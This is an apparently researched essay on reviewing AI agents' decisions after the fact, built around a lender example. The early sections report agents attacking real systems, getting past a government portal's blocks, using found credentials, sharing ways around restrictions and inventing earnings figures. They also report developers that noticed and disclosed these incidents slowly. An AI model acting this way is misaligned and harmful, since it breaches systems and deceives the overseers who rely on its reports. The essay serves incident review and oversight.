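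The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding known cases is a good test of a search, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the designers of this search already knew what the four looked like. The result makes it unlikely that those transcripts contain many more breaches, but they could contain a few.

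People can also make mistakes when they check the flagged cases. In a separate review of the environments in which it trains Claude, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A lender could likewise require a second reviewer to agree before it closes a flagged case.

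### Re-grading the first verdict

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between what a model does and what people intend). Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could reach was simulated. If Claude believed that, the main fault was the open internet connection. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

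Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment with the results that Claude's tools had returned during the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed these results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real only about 1% of the time. It could recognise signs that a system was real but mostly failed to do so while pursuing the task. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, to different degrees in different models.

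The researchers also restarted runs from intermediate points to see what else Claude might have done. In July the company had found it reassuring that the internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran it, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its stopping the first time may have been what Otto calls dumb luck. Developers can replay an agent's decision many times to see whether the recorded choice was typical, which is impossible with a human decision such as a surgeon's during an operation.

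Replays have limits. In the longer ones, another copy of Claude made up outside systems' responses to the agent, and AI graders classified many of the results. A restarted run also inherits whatever the agent had already done, which may push it towards doing more of the same. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the task just before its next action, and 40% of the time when they inserted it three turns earlier.

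The change of verdict affected the remedy. Anthropic could have fixed a purely operational problem by sealing its test environments, but a model that explains away evidence could cause harm elsewhere. The company therefore also added tests for biased reasoning and recklessness to its pre-release checks. It found no single cause of the biased reasoning in the model's training.

Anthropic was judging its own product in both verdicts, which is a good reason to want an outside verdict. It has given METR access to transcripts and employees to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. METR's 5 November report about Anthropic was separate from that investigation and concerned the use of AI to speed up the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

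### OpenAI's review

An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents led the company to review other past activity by its models. In August, OpenAI published its findings about the attack, alongside an independent report from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Much of what the public knows about the wider review comes from governments, journalists and outside researchers.

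The most disputed case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a government portal blocked its access to some data. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent got into the portal anyway and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. The statistics were aggregates, and the government believes the agent saw no personal data.

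Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found the incident on 11 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November, adds that OpenAI had reviewed billions of runs. Its email went to a general address for reporting security flaws, where somebody noticed it a day later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

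| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer notified those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | By 24 July | 27 July, though one victim was still out of reach on 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 10 September |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare incident and another 30 to report it. Better searching could have shortened only the first of those delays. A victim that doesn't know about a breach can't close the gap that let the agent in or check whether anyone else has used it, and late notice may have legal consequences. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that its initial responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)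 reports. Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, said at the hearing that it now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this enabled OpenAI to warn New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

### Was it a hack?

Albanese said that the Medicare agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) challenges that account. Archived copies of the portal's code show that the portal directed visitors to a route that needed no login, so the agent may simply have followed the site's directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the journalist that it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

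The archived code shows that an open route existed, but not whether the agent used it or what the agent did after the portal refused it. The agent's activity logs could show both, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when the article appeared on 25 September. The article also cites a finding by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, that agents it linked to OpenAI had used genuine attack techniques on other websites in May and June while doing ordinary data retrieval. So even if the Medicare agent only followed the site's directions, similar agents had gone further elsewhere.

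OpenAI applied a different standard to three cases involving US government websites and said that none was a breach. Hindustan Times describes the cases, relaying a New York Times report. According to researchers at Transluce, one agent tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website to collect civil rights information. A second agent used login details it had found online to get Census Bureau data that were already public. Other agents posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, on an online forum. OpenAI confirmed the second and third cases and was still investigating the first. The Education Department found no evidence of any effect on its systems.

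An agent that uses login details without permission has made a bad decision, whether the data behind the login turn out to be secret or public. OpenAI may be right that nobody breached anything, but "breach" describes an outcome. If reviewers record only breaches, they will leave out this case, and the developer will miss a warning about what the agent might do on a site that holds private data.

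### Cases that outsiders found first

OpenAI had known about one large episode without telling the public. On 4 September a group of researchers documented roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents began posting in May, sharing answers to timed research tasks and ways around the restrictions on them. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

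OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications about its models. It had instead handled the Hugging Face attack through its security process and disclosed it promptly. The choice of process therefore determined how soon outsiders heard about a case. It could also determine whether a company starts a lookback, because researchers studying an odd behaviour may not think to look for the people it affected.

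Later in September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, together with six more examples. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can now flag a case for investigation and ask the company to publish it, but technical staff decide whether to publish. In one example, an agent used a password-like key it had found exposed online to look for earnings figures, failed to get them and invented some. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says that case was discovered on 25 May, more than three months before the public heard of it.

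OpenAI cautioned that the six examples do not show how often its models misbehave. That is correct, because the examples came from a search for the worst cases. To estimate the rate of misbehavior, the company would have to review a random sample of runs, including ones nobody had reason to suspect.

Governments have begun to ask for more than voluntary disclosure. In November Australia accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, which include compulsory reporting of AI models' misaligned behaviour. According to Infobae, the announcement set no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model counts as out of control. OpenAI has said it would support compulsory disclosure. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases on Australian sites. More cases may emerge from OpenAI's review, which the company said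 in September would take months.

### What to keep, and for how long

A lookback can use only the records that exist when it starts. For every run, the lender should keep:

- the transcript, with the agent's reasoning and every action it took
- the results that its tools returned, such as the payslip as the agent saw it
- the exact version of the model and, if possible, a working copy that reviewers can use for replays
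- the instructions the agent received, including the lending policy in force that day
- the agent's permissions, meaning the systems and data it could reach

Each of these records has a different use. In the weekly wage example, reviewers need the payslip to see that the agent was wrong and the instructions to see why. If the lending policy required the agent to treat every wage as monthly, whoever wrote the policy is at fault. Reviewers also need to know what access the agent had, which may differ from what its developer intended. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access when it did, so a record of the intended permissions would have misled anyone investigating. Network logs are a useful check because a separate system writes them.

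Outsiders can sometimes fill gaps in the records. The researchers who exposed the wiki posts rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, and the Medicare dispute drew on a public archive of old web pages. But these records exist because the agents were on public websites. Only the lender and the companies that work for it keep records of a private loan application.

The EU's AI Act sets a low minimum for keeping logs. Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 applies the same rule to the organisation using the system. Regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, which could mean keeping them longer. These duties will apply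 to credit assessment systems from 2 December 2027.

Six months would be too short a time for the lender to keep its records. If its 300 defaults arrived evenly over the 12-month follow-up window, about 150 would come after it had deleted the records of the approvals. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and was discovered in August, so a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked for it. The lender should keep its records for the whole follow-up window plus the time it needs to investigate, and stop deleting anything relevant as soon as a lookback begins.

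Keeping everything forever would create other problems. Loan files contain payslips and bank statements, which thieves could use, and EU data protection law forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need. The lender could replace the names in older files with codes and store the list matching codes to names separately. Reviewers could then search the files without seeing whose they are, and the lender could still find the people it has to notify.

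### Mistakes that a transcript search cannot find

Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for misconduct, such as agents entering systems, using credentials or sharing files without permission. Misconduct is only one kind of late verdict, but it suits a lookback because most of the evidence is in the transcript from the day of the run, even if nobody reads it for months. For example, a program can scan transcripts for web addresses to find runs in which an agent may have reached the internet.

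Such a scan can't identify a loan that the agent approved using correct figures and the policy it had, but that the borrower stopped repaying in month nine. The transcript would look much like those of loans that borrowers later repaid. If the policy is too generous to seasonal workers, for example, the lender can discover this only by comparing their default rate with everyone else's.

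## Counting outcomes that arrive late or never

To find out whether its policy is too generous to seasonal workers, the lender has to count defaults, and its count will be incomplete. Some borrowers who will default haven't done so yet. Waiting will reveal those defaults, but it won't show whether the 4,000 refused applicants would have repaid.

### Choosing a follow-up window

A window shorter than 12 months would give the lender an answer sooner, but it would miss defaults. Suppose 40% of first-year defaults on the lender's old loans happened in the first six months. If the lender stopped counting then, it would see about 120 of the 300 defaults, and those 120 would not be typical. A borrower who could never afford the loan may default in month two, but a seasonal worker may keep paying until the season ends in month eight. The lender would conclude that seasonal workers were safe borrowers.

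A longer window catches more defaults but adds less and less information about the agent. A default in month 30 is more likely to come from a divorce or a lost job than from anything in the application. The lender may also have replaced the agent several times by then. The lender can reasonably plot the cumulative defaults on old loans and end the window where the curve flattens. If it can't wait that long, it can add an early check and still count defaults until the window closes.

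The lender should set the window before it sees any results. Otherwise a manager could stop counting when the results support their existing opinion of the agent. The lender should also compare loans over equal periods, because loans made 12 months ago will show more defaults than loans made seven months ago, even if the agent chose both groups equally well.

### Correcting for defaults that haven't happened yet

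Statisticians call an outcome censored when follow-up stops before they can tell whether the outcome will occur. At six months, 120 of the 6,000 loans have defaulted and the other 5,880 are censored. The lender knows that each lasted six months but not whether it will last 12. Counting them all as good loans gives a default rate of 2%, which is too low. Leaving them out would be worse, since only defaults would remain.

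A simple correction uses the normal timing of defaults:

estimated rate = observed events ÷ (cases × share of events expected by that time)

For the lender, this is 120 ÷ (6,000 × 0.40) = 120 ÷ 2,400 = 5%. The same estimate can include loans of different ages. If the lender had another 6,000 loans, all three months old, and 15% of defaults normally appear by then, those loans would add 900 to the bottom of the fraction.

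The earlier the lender makes the estimate, the more it depends on luck. If 120 defaults give an estimate of 5%, the true rate plausibly lies between about 4.1% and 5.9%. After one month, when perhaps 2% of a year's defaults have appeared, six defaults would also give an estimate of 5%, but two more or two fewer would change it to 6.7% or 3.3%.

The correction works only if the agent's loans default on the same schedule as the old ones. Suppose the agent approves more people who get into trouble immediately, so that half of its defaults appear by month six. The true default rate is then 120 ÷ 3,000, or 4%, which is what the lender expected, so the alarm is false. If the agent instead tends to offer low payments for the first few months, perhaps only a quarter of its defaults appear by month six, and the true rate is 8%.

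The total of 120 defaults at six months fits all three rates, but the following months will distinguish them. By month 12, the lender should see another 120 defaults if the rate is 4%, 180 if it is 5%, and 360 if it is 8%. The lender should therefore check each month's new defaults against the schedule it assumed. Once the agent's earliest loans have completed the window, the lender can use them to build a new schedule.

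The lender can also lose track of a loan's outcome, for instance by selling the loan. If it sells the loans it considers riskiest, the remaining ones will make the agent's decisions look better than they were, and the correction for timing won't fix that.

### Delayed feedback in advertising

Advertisers face the same problem on a shorter timescale when they predict conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that follow an advertisement. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) dealt with conversions that happened up to a month after the advertisement. Its method combines a model of whether a user will convert with a model of how long conversion takes. If a user hasn't converted after longer than the predicted delay, the advertiser can treat the case as a real negative. If it is too early to tell, the advertiser should leave the case out of the training data.

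The lender could make a similar calculation for each loan. If the 5% estimate is right, 180 of the 5,880 loans still running at six months will default by month 12. Each running loan has about a 3.1% chance of default on average, down from 5% at the start because it has gone half the window without defaulting. If the lender labelled all 5,880 as good and trained an agent on them, it would mislabel 60% of the year's defaults.

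Statisticians studied censoring long before online advertising existed, but Chapelle's paper started a line of research on delayed feedback that continues today. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui and Fujita (2020) weighted training examples differently to make up for conversions that hadn't arrived yet. Their method did better than the existing one on past data and in a live test. A crude version for the lender would count each of the 120 early defaults 2.5 times, which gives 300.

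The timing of conversions is hard to model. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, report that delays differ between advertisers, are sometimes very long, often fit no standard curve and can change over time. So the lender's 40% may be right for its borrowers overall but wrong for the self-employed. More recent research, such as *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026), also predicts the value of sales. Value matters to the lender too, because a borrower who defaults in month two usually leaves more unpaid than one who defaults in month eleven.

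### Predicting defaults from early signs

When few loans have defaulted, the lender can look at early signs of trouble such as missed payments. These are surrogates, like the tumour shrinkage that the FDA accepts under accelerated approval. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2019) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

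Suppose the lender has divided its applications at random between the agent and its human staff, and three months have passed. It starts with old loans whose outcomes it already knows, and works out how often borrowers with each early payment record went on to default within a year. It then applies those rates to the new loans and compares the averages for the two groups. With invented figures:

| Payments missed in first three months | Old loans that defaulted within a year | Share of agent's loans | Share of staff's loans |
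|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 88% | 93% |
| One | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Two or more | 52% | 2% | 2% |
| Predicted default rate | | 5% | 4% |

The lender can thus estimate, nine months early, that using the agent adds one percentage point to the default rate. In symbols, the surrogate index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average long-term outcome Y among past cases with early measurements s and starting characteristics x, such as income. The estimated effect is the average of μ among the agent's loans minus its average among the staff's loans. The table leaves out x for simplicity.

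For the estimate to be correct, the two groups must be similar at the start, which the random split ensures. Early signs must also predict default as well for the new loans as they did for the old ones, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. A recession could violate this condition, because a borrower who misses one payment is less likely to recover when jobs are scarce.

The remaining condition, surrogacy, is that the agent affects default only through the early measurements. If two borrowers have the same file and the same payment record at three months, they must be equally likely to default later, whoever approved them. An agent that offers larger loans could violate this condition, because its borrowers might use up their savings to make the first three months' payments, then default in month seven. Adding account balances to the index would catch some of these cases.

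The lender can't test surrogacy with its data at three months, as Athey and colleagues point out for this kind of set-up. It has final outcomes only for the old loans, which didn't involve the agent.

Surrogacy can fail even if the agent has no separate effect on later payments. Borrowers with rich parents may pay on time in both the first and last months of a loan, so part of the link between the two in the old data comes from family money. If the agent sends reminders that improve payment in the first months, the borrowers' family money doesn't change, so the index will exaggerate the benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes of this kind can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises customers' short-term engagement but makes them less likely to stay. *The Proximal Surrogate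 Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for data with hidden causes.

### How well the surrogate index has worked

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a job-training program for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for nine years. Over that time the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

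Athey and colleagues tested whether someone could have estimated that effect from the early quarters alone. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and built the index from 13,725 people at three other sites. They then compared its estimate with a naive one, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index (points) | Naive estimate (points) |
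|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, while the naive estimate was nearly twice that effect. The program's effect was large at first but then faded, which the index allowed for because early employment predicts later employment only imperfectly. With one quarter of data, the index missed most of the effect.

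This is a good result, but the lender shouldn't rely on it too heavily. Athey and colleagues also used the complete data to check the conditions. Surrogacy looked reasonable with six quarters of data, but comparability failed. Among people with the same background and early record, long-term employment differed by about 1.1 points between Riverside and the other sites. The estimate was still close to the truth, so a close match doesn't prove that the conditions hold. Without the surrogacy condition, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

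Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies. For the lender, that would mean recording which early signs correctly predicted defaults for each version of the agent.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tests the method on more cases, comparing decisions based on the index with decisions based on two months of real data from experiments at Netflix. Of the changes that the index favoured, 79% also had a significant positive result at two months, but the index identified only 65% of the changes with such a result. That may be acceptable for a company that can make up for the missed changes by running more experiments. It is less reassuring for a lender with one agent to judge, and two months is short compared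 with the life of a loan.

Some companies use a simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes an "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. The lender does something similar when it multiplies its six-month default rate by 2.5.

### When an agent optimises the surrogate

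An early sign that predicts an outcome well can stop predicting it once somebody starts rewarding the sign. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising, where clicks predict purchases in old data because people who click on an informative advertisement are often interested in the product. A clickbait advertisement gets many clicks from people with no interest in buying, so an index based only on clicks will rate it highly. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake tend to leave.

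Suppose the lender trains its agent to minimise missed payments in the first three months. The agent may learn to do this by offering very small payments until month four. Its loans then have the same early record as the staff's, with 93% of borrowers missing no payments, so the index predicts a 4% default rate. But a clean record is now weaker evidence that a borrower will repay. If 4% of the borrowers with clean records default, instead of the usual 2%, the true overall rate is almost 5.9%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training favours whatever reduces early missed payments, and small first payments do that more easily than choosing better borrowers.

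*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows that the choice of surrogate matters even without such tricks. After the first month, the researchers could not distinguish a surrogate index's estimates from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But a policy that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Combining early measurements according to how well they predict the long-term outcome is therefore safer than maximising one of them, although an agent could learn to exploit the combination too.

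The lender can protect itself by keeping some early measurements out of training and using them only as checks. If missed payments fall but account balances fall too, something is wrong. The lender should also follow every loan to the end of the window and recalculate the index from the agent's own loans once their outcomes are known.

### Outcomes that nobody will see

None of these methods helps with the 4,000 refusals, because those applicants have no payment record. Without further assumptions, the lender can say only that the default rate would have been between 3% and 43% if it had approved all 10,000 applicants. The rate would have been 3% if every refused applicant had repaid and 43% if none had.

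*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines the same gap in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. The paper's solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

The same method would work with human loan officers. Suppose one officer approves 70% of applicants and another approves 60%, and each gets a random share of the applications. The lender uses a computer model to rank the lenient officer's approved loans by risk. It then removes the riskiest until only 60% of that officer's applicants remain, and compares their default rate with that of the stricter officer's approved applicants. The lender knows whether each remaining applicant defaulted, because the lenient officer approved them all. But the method can't test a model that would approve more people than the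 most lenient officer did.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied similar reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants an algorithm rated as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. Stricter judges also jailed more lower-risk defendants. In one comparison, a stricter group of judges could have made all of its additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but made only about a third from that group.

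Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm could cut missed court appearances by about a quarter without jailing more people. This claim is harder to support, because it involves releasing people whom judges had jailed. Their outcomes if released are unknown, so the researchers filled them in using similar defendants whom judges had released. The jailed defendants might have been more dangerous than those released ones if judges had noticed something in court that was not in the data. But the results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information.

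Hidden information is less of a problem with an agent, because the lender has its transcript. But an agent may be much more consistent than a group of people. If it refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, the lender has no similar approved applicants to compare them with. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give exact estimates only if the recorded information explains which outcomes are missing and every kind of case has some chance of being observed. An agent with a fixed cut-off does not meet the second condition.

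Agreement among copies of an agent is also poor evidence that a refusal was correct, because the copies may all be making the same mistake. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes an earlier method that records a bad outcome for a case when several decision-makers consistently reject it. That is reasonable when the decision-makers reach the same view separately, as ten loan officers might.

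Replacing the agent doesn't remove the gap, because the lender will probably train or test the new one on loans the old one approved. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty as evaluating a new system with data from the system it is meant to improve.

### Lending to some refused applicants at random

The most direct remedy is for the lender to give loans to a random sample of the applicants it refused. For example, it could lend to 200 of the 4,000 and follow them for 12 months. If 20 of them default, the estimated default rate among all refused applicants is 10%, which means about 3,600 of the 4,000 would have repaid. With a sample of 200, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 15%.

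Refusing 3,600 people who would have repaid could still be justified. If the lender earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $8,000 on a default, it breaks even at a default rate of about 7%. At 10%, it loses an average of $260 per loan, so it is right to refuse these applicants unless it can tell which ones will repay.

Suppose 50 of the 200 people in the sample are seasonal workers and only one of them defaults. That suggests the agent may be too strict with seasonal workers, but 50 people are too few to justify changing the policy. The lender could fund more seasonal workers in the next round to gather more evidence.

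The 200 loans would cost the lender about $52,000 on these figures. It can learn more for its money by funding a larger share of borderline refusals, where a change of policy is most likely, but it must then weight the results. If it funds one in ten borderline applicants and one in a hundred of the others, each borderline default counts as ten and each of the others as a hundred. Every refused applicant needs some chance of selection, because the results won't cover anyone who had none.

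It is harder to judge whether the draw is ethical. The 20 defaults also harm the borrowers, who may end up with debts they can't pay and damaged credit records. The other 180 borrowers get and repay loans that the agent would have refused them. The applicants asked for the money, but they don't know that the lender considers them a bad risk. Consumer-credit law may also forbid lending to someone who has failed an affordability check, in which case the lender can't include them in the draw.

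The lender could reduce the harm by excluding people for whom a default would be disastrous, though it would then learn nothing about them. It could also plan to forgive the debts of those who default, without telling borrowers beforehand. If borrowers knew, more of them might stop paying, and the experiment would no longer measure ordinary repayment.

Random exceptions are much harder to defend when a mistake would hurt someone who had no part in the decision. A court could learn a great deal by randomly releasing defendants whom judges consider dangerous, but some of those defendants might commit crimes against other people. Similarly, no company should let an agent run a random sample of the commands its safety checks have blocked. The company could run those commands in an isolated copy of the system instead.

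Credit records offer a cheaper but less reliable check. Some refused applicants will borrow from another lender, and their records may show whether they repaid. But because another lender accepted them, they are likely to be safer than the other refused applicants, and their loans were probably on different terms.

### Why appeals are a biased sample

Some refused applicants appeal or complain, so the lender reviews their cases without needing an experiment. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 appeal and the lender overturns 80 refusals, or 40%. The lender can't infer that 40% of all refusals, or 1,600, were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal if they know their file contains an error. The 80 successful appeals might include nearly all of the agent's mistakes.

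The lender might also have made many more mistakes that nobody challenged. An applicant who doesn't know that the agent misread her payslip has little reason to appeal. Others lack the time or the language skills, or assume that they would lose. The lender can be certain only that at least 80 refusals were wrong. A fall in appeals could mean that the agent has improved or that the appeal form has become harder to find.

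Appeals also correct mistakes in only one direction. Applicants complain when the agent wrongly refuses them, but few complain at the time when it lends them too much. If the lender corrected the agent using only successful appeals, it would keep teaching the agent to approve more people.

The 80 people whose refusals the lender overturned will probably repay more often than the other refused applicants would have, so following them can't fill the gap in the lender's data. Many will have supplied extra evidence, such as a corrected payslip or a letter from an employer, and the lender approved them because that evidence was good. To find out how many unchallenged refusals contain mistakes, the lender should have people re-read a random sample of those files, which costs far less than funding the loans. The reviewers can find a misread payslip this way, but only the randomly funded loans can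 show whether applicants whom the agent refused under a correctly applied policy would have repaid.

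## Tracing an outcome back to the decision that caused it

Even with a complete count of defaults, the lender wouldn't know which ones its agent caused. A borrower who lost her job in month six might have defaulted no matter who handled her application. The agent's decision caused the default only if a different decision would have prevented it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the lender has to estimate it.

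The estimate depends on what the lender compares the agent's decision with. A refused loan can't default, so compared with refusal, every approval causes any default that follows. The lender learns more by comparing the agent with an alternative it might actually have used, such as its human staff, another version of the agent, or the same agent with one mistake corrected.

### Comparing similar cases

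Suppose the agent sets the repayment schedules for 1,000 seasonal workers, and 90 of them default. Staff set the schedules for another 1,000, and 60 default. If the two groups are alike in every other way, the agent's schedules added 30 defaults. But the comparison doesn't show which of the 90 borrowers would have repaid on a staff schedule. The agent may also have caused more than 30 defaults, for example by causing 40 and preventing 10 others.

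A random split makes the two groups alike on average. Without one, the lender can compare borrowers who share a branch, month and type of income, but this accounts only for differences the lender has recorded.

The lender can also run a new version of the agent on old applications to see what it would have decided. If the new version offers a borrower the same schedule as the old one did, the lender already knows the outcome, but it has no record of how the borrower would have coped with a different schedule.

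### Reweighting recorded decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses one agent's recorded decisions to estimate how a different agent would have done. It works if the original agent sometimes made the choices the new one would make, and if somebody recorded how likely the original agent was to make each choice.

Suppose the agent offers each borrower either a large loan or a small one, partly at random. It offers small loans to 10% of salaried borrowers and 50% of self-employed ones. The lender wants to know what would happen if everyone got a small loan. With invented figures for 2,000 borrowers:

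| Borrower and loan | Chance of this offer | Borrowers | Defaults | Each default counts as | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, small | 10% | 100 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Self-employed, small | 50% | 500 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Salaried, large | 90% | 900 | 36 | 1.11 | 40 |
| Self-employed, large | 50% | 500 | 60 | 2 | 120 |

The raw default rates are nearly equal, 7.0% for small loans and 6.9% for large ones, because most of the small loans went to self-employed borrowers, who default more often. The weights correct for this. Only one in ten salaried borrowers got a small loan, so each one who did counts as ten. The estimated default rate is 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5% if everyone gets a small loan and 160 ÷ 2,000 = 8% if everyone gets a large one.

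The general formula is

V = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the outcome of case i, xᵢ is what the agent knew, and aᵢ is what it did. The original agent would take that action with probability p, and the new agent would take it with probability π. Statisticians call p the propensity, so this is called the inverse-propensity estimate. In the example, π is 1 for every small loan and 0 for every large one.

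Rare choices make the estimate unreliable. One more default among the 100 salaried borrowers with small loans would raise the estimate from 5% to 5.5%. If the agent had never offered small loans to salaried borrowers, p would be zero and the lender would have no estimate for them.

When an agent is built on a language model, its logs rarely contain the probability of a decision, because the model assigns probabilities to words and can express the same decision in many ways. The lender can avoid this problem by having a separate program draw the loan size at random and record the probability. Otherwise, the lender can rerun the old request many times on the same version of the agent and count how often it makes each decision. This estimate is imprecise for rare decisions. If two reruns in 100 produce a small loan, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%, so the weight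 could be from about 14 to 200.

The method also becomes unreliable over long runs because the probabilities multiply. Suppose the original agent had a 50% chance of making the new agent's choice at each of 20 steps. Only about one run in a million would match the new agent throughout, and that run would be counted about a million times. The lender should therefore use off-policy evaluation only for one or two important choices, such as loan size.

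### Replaying a run with one step changed

A developer can investigate a single run by restoring it to an earlier point, changing one action and letting the agent continue. Anthropic restarted runs this way to see whether its agents' recorded choices were typical. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replays to test whether AI models can find the mistake that made an agent fail.

Canale and Soulis study agents that work in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A program checks the final result, including whether each refund is right to the cent. The researchers collected 62 runs in which an agent failed and kept failing when it tried again. They showed each run to 13 models and asked each model to name one step to change and the action to replace it with. The software then restored the exact state before that step,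 carried out the new action and let the original agent finish the task by itself. It repeated this five times for each proposed change.

An agent might succeed on a second try without any help, so Canale and Soulis also replayed its original action five times from the same step. They call this the placebo. The score, causal repair, is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo. The subtraction is important because the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time even when the software picked a step at random and changed nothing.

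Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3. None of the differences between models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15.2 points in a separate test at that setting.

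In one run, an agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email at step 43 of 44. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five replays, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two others told the agent to look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five replays, compared with none for the placebo. After another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, the agent failed every replay, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original refund.

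A successful repair does not identify a single root cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can make the run succeed. A manager who wants the right refund only needs the repair at step 40, but a developer who wants to prevent the next mistake needs to know about step 5.

Replays are still a better test than asking people or models to label the decisive step. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always blaming the last step scored 67% to 96% on existing tests that rely on labels. When Canale and Soulis forced one model to change only the last step, its causal repair fell from 45.2 points to 28.1.

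The same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also did worse when it had to prevent failures instead of explaining them. In a second test, it monitored runs in progress and could replace one action before an irreversible step, without knowing how the run would end. Its causal repair on the same 62 failures was 30.6 points. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tests, so the weakness may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

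These results come from one simulated workplace, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The diagnoses of individual runs were also unstable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

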